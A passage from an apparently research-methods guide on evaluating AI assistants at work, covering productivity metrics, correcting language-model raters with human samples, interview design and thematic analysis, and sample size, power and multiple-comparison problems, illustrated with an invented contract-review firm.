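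The assignment most relevant to the invented firm was drafting a non-disclosure agreement, the only assignment about a business transaction rather than a dispute. Neither tool improved the quality of this work.

The trial also reported large productivity gains, of 34% to 140% in an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* and 50% to 130% in the journal version. The registration defines productivity as overall quality divided by minutes, a measure that can reward fast, poor work. Because the lowest possible score was 1, a student who handed in something worthless after 10 minutes would have a productivity of 0.1, twice that of a student who earned a 6 in two hours. By a similar measure, the invented reviewers were 3% more productive with the assistant, finding 0.284 clauses per minute instead of 0.276, even though the firm lost 11 minutes per contract. An employer should look at quality and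 time separately, or assign a penalty to mistakes as the firm did.

The students also reported their own times. The researchers publicly registered the trial about six weeks after the experiment ended, so the registration can't show that they chose these measures before collecting data.

A 2026 trial by Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues may help explain why average effects are small. About 100 law students analysed sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. TaxProf Blog reports that early use of AI tended to improve weak first drafts and make excellent ones worse. Some of this pattern would appear without AI, because a very high or low grade is partly luck and the next one tends to be closer to average. Isolating AI's effect therefore requires a comparison with students of similar ability who worked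 without it.

### The cost to the next person

Some faults appear only when someone else has to build on the work. *Echoes of AI*, the two-phase experiment described earlier, tested for such faults directly. Developers first added a feature to a recipe-search application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned different developers to extend code from one group or the other.

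| Second-phase result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who submitted working code | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more with AI-assisted code, so the study can't rule out a large time saving or a substantial slowdown. The researchers had planned for 128 developers in this phase but got 75.

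The study could have missed a problem for two reasons. It excluded code that failed the acceptance tests, and only a third of the 225 developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. Many of the others may never have started, but if the AI-assisted code made more people give up, the completion times would not show it. CodeHealth was also averaged over the whole application of about 2,500 lines, and developers in the first phase typically added fewer than 200, so even poor additions would have changed the score very little.

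The study ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it provides little evidence about code that agents write with less human involvement. But its design would suit other work. For example, the invented firm could give finished reviews to new lawyers and time how long each takes to negotiate the contract using them.

### Language models as raters

A language model can score thousands of documents far more quickly and cheaply than experts can, but it tends to give higher scores to longer answers and to text from similar models. When it compares two answers, their order can also affect the result. A bias towards AI-written text is particularly harmful in a study of assistants because it raises scores only in the assisted condition.

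Dell'Acqua and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 grade the shoe tasks. GPT-4 gave much higher scores, averaging 7.1 for work done without AI, compared with 4.4 from the human graders. But the benefit from AI was similar, at 1.2 to 1.3 points in GPT-4's scores and 1.3 to 1.5 in the humans'. In percentages, the benefit looks much smaller in GPT-4's scores (17% to 19%, compared with 30% to 34%), mainly because they started higher.

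Researchers often compare a model's scores with experts' scores on a small sample and, if the two agree well enough, use the model alone to score the rest. Kim (2026) objects in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that agreement doesn't prove the model's scores measure the same thing as the experts' scores. Agreement can also vary widely between criteria. In one study Kim cites, weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

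Kim proposes keeping the human ratings and using the model's to make them go further. The model rates every document, and experts rate a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

average quality = model's average for all documents + average of (human rating − model rating) in the sample

If the model is too generous, the second term corrects for it. In a study that compares conditions, researchers should make this correction separately for each one. Suppose a firm rates several hundred memos:

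| | With assistant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average rating | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Human minus model, in the sample | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Corrected average | 4.9 | 4.8 |

Using only the model's scores would have shown a benefit of 0.6 points, but most of that came from the model's bias toward the assisted memos. Applying the same correction to every memo's score would have left the 0.6-point difference unchanged.

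How many human ratings this saves depends on how well the model predicts them. Rearranged, Kim's formula is:

human ratings needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n − R²)

Here, n is the number of documents that experts would have to rate without a model, N is the number the model rates, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If n is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, experts need to rate only 65 documents. Having the model rate more documents can't reduce the number experts need to rate below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7).

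An R² of 0.7 means a correlation of about 0.84, which is a lot to expect for professional writing. If a model predicted an expert's grade only as well as Noy and Zhang's graders predicted each other's, with a correlation of 0.44, R² would be 0.19, and experts would still have to rate at least 161 of the 200 documents. The formula also relies on an R² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the study will have too few human ratings.

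Researchers can need slightly fewer human ratings if experts rate more of the documents on which the model is unreliable. In Kim's examples, this took up to 13% fewer human ratings than sampling all documents equally. The invented firm has only 24 lists of clauses to compare with its answer key, so it doesn't need a model and can have two lawyers score them all.

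## Conducting and analysing the interviews

In the invented example, reviewers finished sooner with the assistant but missed two more planted problems per contract. They may have believed the assistant's wrong answers, or skipped clauses it did not mention. The scores fit both explanations, so the researchers have to look at what the reviewers did and ask them about it.

### What interviews can and cannot show

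Interviews can explain behaviour that looks odd in the records. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, 33 of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL described neither the task nor the database. One participant explained that he had left out the task description on purpose, because it might influence how the model interpreted the query. Other participants may not have thought to include it.

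Interviews can also uncover effects that nobody planned to measure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, interviewed 19 heavy users of language models in 2024. One, who worked in cybersecurity, relied almost entirely on a model to propose security checks and to validate them. Timing the work would have shown only that it was fast. Rethink Priorities used the interviews to choose questions for later surveys, and warned readers not to treat its counts as representative.

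Participants sometimes reveal faults in the study itself. For example, developers told METR that they were holding back tasks. Similarly, one of the contract reviewers might mention that a colleague had warned her about the planted errors.

Interviews cannot replace timing the work, and they give poor estimates of how common an experience is. If three of the twelve reviewers say they stopped checking the assistant's answers, the share among similar reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. That range assumes the interviewer asked everyone about checking. In a semi-structured interview that may not happen, and a reviewer who never mentioned checking may also have stopped doing it.

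### Writing and testing the guide

An interview guide lists the topics and prepared questions. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres. They first tested their guide in trial interviews with three security researchers, who played the part of an analyst. After these trials, they reordered the guide by topic instead of by research question, so that the conversation flowed better. They also made general questions narrower, asking about the technical challenges of using a model instead of the challenges in general. People playing a role can show that a question is confusing, but not whether real analysts can answer it. The invented firm should therefore test its guide on its pilot reviewers, who will have just done the task.

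Thurner and colleagues' interviews averaged 79 minutes, with a five-minute break. That is too long for reviewers who have already worked through two contracts, so the firm reserves 30 minutes for every reviewer. In the SQL study, the researchers interviewed participants only when time permitted, so they probably heard least from those who had struggled longest.

The interviewer watches the session and notes moments to ask about. If he picks only dramatic ones, he will hear mostly about failures, so the firm sets a rule: the first answer the reviewer used, the first she rejected and the longest pause. For the baseline review, he picks matching moments with the search tool. He then works through a short guide:

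- "Take me through how you reviewed the first contract." He asks the same about the second.
- "At this point the assistant listed three notice periods. What did you do next?" He plays the recording as he asks.
- "Was there an answer you decided not to use?"
- "How did you decide whether to check an answer?"
- "Did anything today make you work differently from usual?"

His follow-ups should be neutral, such as "What happened then?" or "Can you show me?" He shouldn't praise an answer or reveal whether the assistant was right. The wording of the main questions matters just as much:

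| Leading question | Better question | What the leading question assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How much easier was it to find contradictions with the assistant? | How did you look for contradictions in each contract? | That it was easier |
| You checked its answers, didn't you? | What did you do after it gave this answer? | That a careful reviewer would say yes |
| Was it annoying when it made mistakes? | Was there an answer you didn't use? Tell me about it. | That she noticed mistakes and minded them |

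It is also useful to ask whether the person has done something or only expects it. Thurner and colleagues asked this whenever it was unclear, and labelled each claim accordingly. Their participants described 15 uses for language models. They valued models for repetitive work such as writing incident reports, and one participant's centre moved from testing models for this to using them regularly during the study. About half imagined a model detecting unusual activity in log data by itself, but the labels show that nobody described having done this. Most rejected models for core decisions such as analysing incidents, worrying that analysts would rely on the model too much and miss real attacks.

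All 25 participants had used language models before, and many came through the researchers' own contacts, so sceptics who avoid the tools are missing. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, when models were improving quickly, so an early participant and a late one who disagreed about what a model can do may both have been right.

### Thinking aloud during the task

Researchers can instead ask people to think aloud while they work. In the classic form, people only voice their thoughts, while in the relaxed form they also explain them, often because the researcher asks.

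Both forms of thinking aloud slow people down. According to *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, the classic form had little effect apart from making tasks longer, while the relaxed form also changed how people moved around websites and raised their mental workload. MeasuringU gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment: tasks took about 37% longer with the classic form and 85% longer with the relaxed form. Everyone did the classic session first, so the gap may partly reflect the order. *Usability Testing* summarises a meta-analysis which also found that the classic form lengthened tasks without otherwise changing behaviour, but it cites later studies in which the classic form affected people's sense of time and, when there were interruptions, their behaviour.

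Thinking aloud can distort the comparison even when participants do it in both conditions. Reviewer 1 took 60 minutes with the search tool and 45 with the assistant, a time ratio of 0.75. If talking had made both reviews 37% longer, the ratio would have stayed the same, but the saving would have grown from 15 minutes to about 21. If talking had added ten minutes to each review, the ratio would have been 0.79. Thinking aloud can also make participants run out of time. Participants in the SQL study thought aloud and had 20 minutes per task, and some of those who ran out of time might have finished if they had worked silently.

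The firm therefore lets its reviewers work silently and shows them parts of the recording afterwards. In a meta-analysis of 29 studies, *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, Hertzum (2024) found that people who commented afterwards gave more explanations and described more problems, though the whole session took longer. People also forget what they were thinking or invent a plausible reason. The recording can remind a reviewer that she skipped a clause, but it can't confirm why. There is less reason to avoid thinking aloud during the task when participants aren't timed.

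### Politeness towards the researcher's tool

People who know that the interviewer built the tool, or hopes it will succeed, tend to speak well of it. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this in 450 short interviews with male university students and rickshaw drivers in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, 200 of them watched the same video clip on two identical phones, and the interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Of these, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, so those with a preference chose hers by 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1.

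In the second experiment, one clip was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Each row of the table covers 50 people.

| Participants | Who claimed the worse clip | Preferred worse clip | Preferred better clip | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
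| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Politeness may be only part of the explanation. The interviewer said she was trying to improve video players, so some people may have expected the new one to be better. But that expectation can't easily explain why drivers chose the worse clip more often for the foreign interviewer than for the local one. Dell and colleagues could not tell whether the foreign interviewer's status or the presence of a translator made the difference.

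Other researchers cannot use the 2.5 ratio to correct their own results, because these participants saw each clip once, for 21 seconds, while a contract reviewer has most of an hour's experience to draw on. However, the students were close to the interviewers in education and status, as professionals often are to theirs, and a fifth of them still chose the obviously worse clip. Even detailed and confident praise is weak evidence that a tool is good, since one student praised the new player's frame rate for reducing blur when the two clips he had watched were identical.

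Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers avoid associating themselves with any particular design and ask for facts more than opinions. At the firm, the interviewer should be someone who did not build or choose the assistant and doesn't manage the reviewers. The interviewer can introduce the study as a comparison of two ways to review contracts. When a reviewer says that she always checked the quoted clause, the interviewer can compare this with the recording.

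Professionals also want to appear careful. Thurner and colleagues told participants that they would not evaluate their security practices, but still suspected that some had overstated how thoroughly they checked a model's output. The firm can promise not to pass on individual answers. It also has to remove identifying details from quotations, because with only twelve reviewers, colleagues could recognise someone from the contract she mentions.

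To draw out criticism, Thurner and colleagues had participants sketch an ideal way of working with a model and then argue against it. This makes criticism part of the task, so it no longer seems rude. It can also produce objections that participants don't hold, which researchers should not count as complaints.

### From passages to a theme

Thematic analysis starts with codes, which are short labels for what is going on in a passage. These are three invented passages from the firm's interviews:

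| Reviewer | Passage | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "By the second half I'd stopped opening the clauses. It had been right every time." | Stops checking after a run of correct answers |
| 4 | "It said there were no conflicts in the payment section. I didn't believe it, so I read the whole thing again." | Rereads when the assistant finds nothing |
| 12 | "If it quoted the clause, I could check it in seconds. If it just summarised, I had to go looking." | Checks quotations quickly and summaries slowly |

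A coder could have labelled reviewer 3's passage "trusts the assistant". But she described what she did, and the more specific code keeps that.

The researcher next looks for a theme that connects the codes. A theme that fits all three passages is "How much reviewers checked depended on what the assistant's answers were like". Reviewer 3 responded to a run of correct answers, reviewer 4 to an answer that found nothing, and reviewer 12 to the lack of a quotation. "Checking" would not work as a theme because it only names a topic, and "Reviewers do not trust the assistant" is a claim that reviewer 3 contradicts.

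He then goes back through all twelve transcripts for passages that do not fit the theme. If reviewer 8 said she checks every payment clause because mistakes there cost the most, he would have to narrow the theme or add that some reviewers went by the risk in the contract instead. He should also check reviewer 3's account against the recordings, because it is wrong if she kept opening clauses until the end. The theme suggests a possible reason for the extra missed problems, which the firm can examine when it combines the interviews with the scores.

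### When two coders should agree

Whether the firm should have a second person code the interviews independently depends on the kind of thematic analysis it uses. In codebook methods, a team settles on a list of defined codes and applies them to every transcript. In reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, codes keep changing as the researcher's understanding grows. The researcher also acknowledges that her own background and decisions shape the findings, as *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) explains.

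Measures such as Cohen's kappa suit codebook analysis, where two people should apply a definition in the same way, but not reflexive analysis, where two good researchers may reasonably read a passage differently. Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, describe judging reflexive work by rater agreement as a mismatch between method and standard. Readers can instead look for a clear account of how the researcher reached the conclusions. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, one researcher did all the coding, kept notes on analytic decisions and had participants check the findings.

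Many studies fall between these two approaches. Thurner and colleagues had two people code every interview independently, then settle their differences and update a shared codebook. They did not calculate agreement between the coders because they considered coding interpretive. That is reasonable for their themes, but they also reported whether "a few" participants or "a majority" held a view. These claims depend on consistent coding, so an agreement figure would have been useful.

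The firm could do the same more explicitly by having one researcher develop the themes and two people separately record a few simple facts from each transcript, such as whether the reviewer described rejecting an answer. Only those facts need a measure of how often the two people agree.

### Saturation

Researchers often stop interviewing when further interviews add nothing new, a point they call saturation. Thurner and colleagues stopped after 25 interviews because no substantial new themes or codes had appeared from the 19th onwards.

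Supporters of saturation value it as a practical reason to stop interviewing once no new codes appear. It works best when the codes are concrete, such as a list of uses for a tool. Reflexive researchers object that interviews don't contain a fixed amount of meaning, so the point at which new codes stop appearing depends partly on the analyst. A researcher can reread an old transcript and see something new in it, and one who uses broad codes will run out of new ones sooner than one who uses narrow codes.

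Probability gives another reason for caution. Suppose one reviewer in ten holds some view, and anyone who holds it will mention it. The chance that it comes up at least once in 12 interviews with randomly chosen reviewers is:

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, or 72%

If one in ten people holds a view, 12 interviews have a 28% chance of missing it completely. Raising the chance of hearing it to 90% would take 22 interviews. A run of interviews with nothing new is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven in a row would miss such a view 48% of the time. Thurner and colleagues' full set of 25 would miss it only about 7% of the time. In practice, the chance of missing a view is usually higher, because participants forget to mention things and researchers rarely choose participants at random.

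The firm should report that it interviewed all twelve reviewers and describe how varied their experience was. It does not need to claim saturation, because the number of reviewers in the experiment determined the number of interviews.

### Language models as coding aids

Language models can suggest codes and group them into themes, but researchers disagree about whether they should. In the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) speak for 419 researchers in 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis requires a human who can reflect on their own position, and they also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of these concerns but does not think they justify rejecting every use. She would separate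 AI-led from human-led analysis. Karhu and colleagues see more room for models in work that aims for consistency, where researchers can measure a model's agreement with human coders.

Even when a model's codes closely match a researcher's, they can lose part of what someone meant. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compared two analyses of interviews with 31 disabled students, one by a researcher and one by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One student worried that robots might have biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and the model coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". An automatic measure rated these two codes as the most similar pair in the study, although the model's code left out ableism, which is prejudice against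 disabled people.

The two analyses also grouped passages differently. Their agreement score was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. For example, the human theme of power and control was spread over three of the model's themes. But Markelius and colleagues had only one human analysis, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with it more than the model did. The researcher who judged the codes also knew which ones came from the model.

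Low agreement with human coders does not prove that a model is worse. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers and other educators had sent to an AI tool. Pairs of people overlapped more in their choice of codes (0.52, where 1 means identical) than people and models did (0.30). However, an education expert who compared sets of codes without knowing who had produced them preferred the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. Only one expert judged the codes, and the messages were short and the codebook fixed, so the result may not apply to themes from long interviews.

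Large projects gain the most from such help. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026) covers 167 interviews about diabetes care, totalling about 1.3 million words. When the researchers gave the model a whole interview and a code's definition, its answers were vague and missed relevant passages. They then broke each code into narrower questions and used software to find relevant passages for the model to draw on. They also added questions about problems and barriers, because its answers leaned towards positive findings. A script confirmed that every quotation appeared in the transcript, and the researchers did the final interpretation themselves.

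The researchers had learned from a smaller task, summarising practices across clinics, that they could not leave the analysis to the model. Its summaries included material whether or not it was useful, and missed telling details such as a clinic run by medical assistants for patients who needed tests in person. Two researchers worked 30% and 55% faster when they started from its output, but these figures are rough because each did a different topic by hand.

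Researchers who start from a model's suggestions may also accept too many of them. When Sharma and colleagues had 18 researchers analyse Reddit discussions with their coding tool, the final themes matched the model's suggestions perfectly. The suggestions may have been excellent, but the participants may also have seen little reason to change them in a two-hour session with an unfamiliar tool. Sharma and colleagues also found that novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much. Their tool discards any quotation that doesn't match the source word for word, which removes invented quotations but not real ones that the model has misinterpreted.

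Having people code first is safer. The SQL researchers coded 136 prompts themselves, then asked two models whether to keep or change each label. The first author made the final decisions and changed eight labels.

The firm's twelve interviews would come to about 55,000 words at the rate people spoke in Ronaghi and colleagues' study, which one person can read in a day. The researcher should read all of it, choose the codes and write the themes himself. He could then give a model a draft theme and ask for every passage that contradicts it, provided the reviewers have consented and the firm allows the system to handle confidential client information. He would still have to read each passage in context before changing the theme.

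## Sample size and what a small study can show

The invented firm tested twelve reviewers, a typical number. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 papers on language-model tools that help people make or read charts, maps and other graphics. In 25 of the papers, people other than the authors tried the tool, with a median of 12 participants. Seven of those 25 papers measured task time, ten measured accuracy and three used the NASA-TLX. Twelve people can be enough to find out what is wrong with a tool, but too few to measure most effects on time, workload or quality.

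### Where the number twelve comes from

The use of 12 participants is partly a custom. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, counted the participants in studies published at the 2014 CHI conference. The most common sample size was 12, in 57 of the 560 studies that reported one, and the median was 18. Such counts show what a conference tends to accept, but Caine warns that a number is not right just because many others have used it. She also objects to reviewers who reject a study as "too small" without saying what it is too small for. A study does not become valid at a particular sample size; each extra participant adds some information, though less than the one before.

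Few researchers calculate how many participants they need. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found a power analysis in 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers.

Another source of small samples is a rule for finding faults in an interface. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, gives this formula:

share of faults found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

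If each user reveals a share L of the faults, n users would together find 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ of them. L was typically 31% in the projects studied, so five users would find 84% of the faults (1 − 0.69⁵). If L were only 10%, five users would find 41%.

The five-user rule is unreliable even for finding usability problems, its intended purpose. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticises the formula's assumptions about how users differ, and warns that results can mislead about how frequent and severe the problems are even when the total count is right.

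Finding a fault is much easier than estimating an effect, because a fault only has to appear once. If one of five reviewers cannot open a clause from the assistant's answer, the firm knows about the problem and can fix it. One person's result does not show the average effect, and an average over five people depends on which five take part. If the firm had recruited only reviewers 4, 6, 8, 11 and 12, it would have measured a 9% slowdown. With only reviewers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, it would have measured a 29% time saving.

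Researchers sometimes justify a sample with the fault-finding rule and then use the same sample to estimate effects. *CollaClassroom* (Sayeed, Saiem and colleagues, 2025) tested a group-study tool with twelve university students, citing the rule and CHI custom. That is reasonable for its usability questions, but the paper also reports a correlation of 0.61 between how valuable students expected the language model to be and how they judged it afterwards. With twelve people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.88, so the true correlation could be very strong or close to zero.

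### Power in the invented study

A power analysis starts from the size of effect that researchers want to be able to detect and the spread of the results. For the invented study, the spread is the standard deviation of the twelve log time ratios, 0.237. A 10% saving is a time ratio of 0.90, whose logarithm is −0.105. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a good approximation is:

people needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² + 2

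= 7.85 × (0.237 ÷ 0.105)² + 2 = 42

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The 2 corrects for estimating the spread from the same small sample.

| True saving | Power with 12 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 170 |
| 10% | 29% | 42 |
| 15% | 58% | 19 |
| 20% | 84% | 11 |

A study with twelve reviewers has 80% power only if the assistant's true saving in task time is about 19% or more. If the true saving is 10%, the study will miss it about seven times out of ten. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many reviewers.

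The firm would need about 67 people per condition, or 134 in all, to detect a 10% time saving if each reviewer worked in only one condition instead of both and the times varied as they do in the invented data.

These numbers are rough because twelve people are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.40, so the number of reviewers needed to detect a 10% saving could be anywhere from about 22 to 117. A firm that uses a small pilot to plan a larger study should assume a standard deviation somewhat above the pilot's.

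The sample size calculation should not use the effect found in the pilot. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that preliminary estimates tend to be too large when they look interesting enough to follow up. They recommend taking a plausible effect from outside evidence. They also warn against planning around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller still. That warning suits a scientist who wants to know whether an effect exists, but a firm deciding whether to pay for a licence has less reason to worry about missing a saving too small to cover the cost.

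Published power figures are worth checking. Caine calculates that a within-subjects experiment with 17 people, the average for those held in person, has a power of 0.49 to find a large effect. That figure fits what is conventionally called a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations). For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the power is about 0.87. A 10% saving in the invented study is 0.44 standard deviations, so the medium effect is the relevant case.

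### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also tends to inflate the results that reach significance. With the spread in the invented study, the average saving among twelve reviewers has to be at least 14% to be statistically significant. If the assistant really saves 10%, the firm can get a significant result only by overestimating the saving. If many firms ran this study and announced only significant savings, about 29% of them would announce one, and the announced savings would average about 16%.

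Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and below about 10% a significant result may well point in the wrong direction. If the hypothetical assistant saved only 2%, about one in five significant results would show a slowdown.

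Whether a study is too small depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

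Lakens (2025) objects to these calculations in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He considers the idea of a wrong-sign error incoherent and would rather teach researchers about the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations, especially for understanding results selected because they were significant. The dispute makes little difference to the firm, because the critical effect size also shows the problem. The firm's critical effect size is the 14% saving, so if the true saving is a plausible 10%, any significant saving it observes will be an overestimate.

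Ortloff and colleagues used a language model to extract effect sizes from CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023. They found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies exaggerated them. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.24 for within-subjects designs and −0.29 for between-subjects designs. Exaggeration is probably not the whole explanation, since researchers who expect a large effect can sensibly recruit fewer people.

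The exaggeration comes from selecting which results to report, so the firm can avoid it by reporting its time ratio whatever the value. Its estimated 13.5% saving is uncertain, but the firm did not pick it for being large.

### Several outcomes and one lucky result

Measuring many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, a significant result when there is no real effect. In the photograph-editing example, six independent ratings gave a 26% chance of at least one false positive. NASA-TLX items usually rise and fall together, which lowers that chance but still leaves it above 5%.

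*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) illustrates the problem. It tests a tool that helps developers find out why an AI coding agent went wrong. The tool shows the agent's work as a conversation, with one-sentence summaries and a record of every code change. Twelve people took part, six computer science students and six PhD candidates. Half used the tool and half read the agent's logs in an ordinary code editor. Each person answered 14 questions about one agent's work and looked for a bug in two other agents. After each task, they rated five NASA-TLX items, all but physical demand.

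Five items and three tasks make 15 tests, of which three were significant: performance and effort on the question task, and frustration on one of the bug tasks. If AgentStepper had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result, but only about a 4% chance of three or more. The three results are therefore some evidence of an effect, but weaker evidence than the 4% suggests, because the tests are not independent. If AgentStepper's group happened to include a few people who give low ratings to everything, several results would become significant together.

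Hutter and Pradel acknowledge that their small sample limits the study's power. They put more weight on the direction of the results, since AgentStepper's users reported a lower workload on every item in every task. Average frustration, for example, was 2.4 out of 7 with the tool and 5.4 without it. Their reading is reasonable as a first indication, but all 15 comparisons come from the same two groups of people, so they are not independent confirmations.

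Multiplying the p-value by the number of ratings, as in the photograph-editing example, is Bonferroni's method. Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of getting any false positives to the same level. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Suppose the three smallest of six p-values are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.030. Bonferroni's method turns them into 0.024, 0.054 and 0.180, so one remains significant. Holm's method gives 0.024, 0.045 and 0.120, so two remain significant.

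Correcting for multiple tests can leave a small study with almost no chance of finding a significant result. With 15 tests, Bonferroni's method requires a p-value below 0.0033. Hutter and Pradel compared ranks, and with six people per group the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.0022, when every rating in one group is below every rating in the other. For the bug tasks, they excluded one AgentStepper user who already knew the agents. With five people against six, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0043, so no result on those tasks could meet the Bonferroni threshold.

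It is usually better to name one main outcome before the study and test only that. Hutter and Pradel could have averaged each person's 15 ratings and compared the two groups once, which would have tested the consistent trend without needing a correction for multiple comparisons. They could still have reported the separate items as exploratory. The invented firm chose the time ratio as its main outcome in advance, so its workload and quality results are worth reporting even if they are not significant.

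In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that checks a language model's plans against rules the user has approved and lets the user adjust each rule's strictness with sliders. Twelve people compared the full tool with three reduced versions on four rating scales. The researchers corrected for the three comparisons on each scale but not for the use of four scales. Multiplying their p-values by four to correct for this leaves five of the seven significant results below 0.05. The p-value for the only significant result in favour of the sliders rises from 0.047 to 0.19, so the study provides little statistical evidence that the sliders helped.

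### Twelve people doing ten tasks

If twelve people do ten tasks each, the study has 120 results but only twelve participants. A fast reviewer is fast on most contracts, so the firm learns less from her tenth result than from a new reviewer's first.

On each of the two bug tasks in Hutter and Pradel's study, three of the five AgentStepper users found the bug, compared with one of the six people without it. Hutter and Pradel describe the difference as significant for both tasks, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.24 for each. Combining the tasks gives six of ten against two of twelve, and the usual approximation for the researchers' test then gives a p-value of about 0.04, which may be where the claim comes from. However, this treats 22 answers from 11 people as if they came from 22 people, and even then an exact test gives 0.07. AgentStepper may well help people find bugs, especially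 when the agent's log wrongly records success, but these counts do not establish that it does.

Participants can also give similar results because they worked together. The twelve students in Sayeed and colleagues' study used the tool in groups of two to four, so there were at most six groups. A lively discussion could have raised the ratings of everyone in a group.

If each person did the same number of tasks, researchers can average each person's results first and compare the averages. A mixed-effects model is more flexible. It estimates the average effect of the assistant while allowing people and tasks to differ:

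log(time) = a + b × A + person + (person's response × A) + task + error

A is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it, so e^b is the typical ratio of time with the assistant to time without it. "Person" is how much slower or faster someone usually is, and "person's response" is how much more or less the assistant helps her than the average person. "Task" is how much longer or shorter a contract takes than average. The model treats the people and tasks as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. It can handle unequal numbers of tasks, and it pulls estimates towards the average when they are based on few results.

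Leaving out the person's response can make the interval for b much too narrow, a weakness of the code-reading study described earlier. Suppose each of the twelve reviewers did ten contracts, five in each condition, giving 60 pairs of times. Suppose also that half of the variance in the log time ratios (0.237² ÷ 2, or 0.028) comes from lasting differences in how much the assistant helps people, and half from chance variation between contracts and days. The standard error is then:

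√(0.028 ÷ 12 + 0.028 ÷ 60) = 0.053

Treating the 60 pairs as 60 different people would give a standard error of 0.031. The extra contracts are still useful, because one pair per reviewer would give a standard error of 0.068. But the standard error cannot fall below 0.048 without more reviewers, however many contracts the twelve review.

The number of tasks limits what a study can show in the same way. The firm used two contracts, which are too few to estimate how much contracts vary. The firm's interval therefore applies only to these two contracts and others very like them. To learn about its contracts in general, the firm should give different reviewers different contracts drawn from last year's work.

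Lee and colleagues had each person use all four versions of the tool in two scenarios, which produced eight sets of ratings per person. They cite another paper to support their claim that this design has acceptable power, but do not calculate the power of their own study. Their standard test also assumes that each set of ratings comes from a different person, and they mention no adjustment for this. The p-values could be too small, because several ratings from one person partly duplicate each other, or too large, because the test ignores that people are being compared with themselves.

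### When there is no significant difference

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in how easy the four versions were to use, but a study of twelve people is too small to show that they were equally easy.

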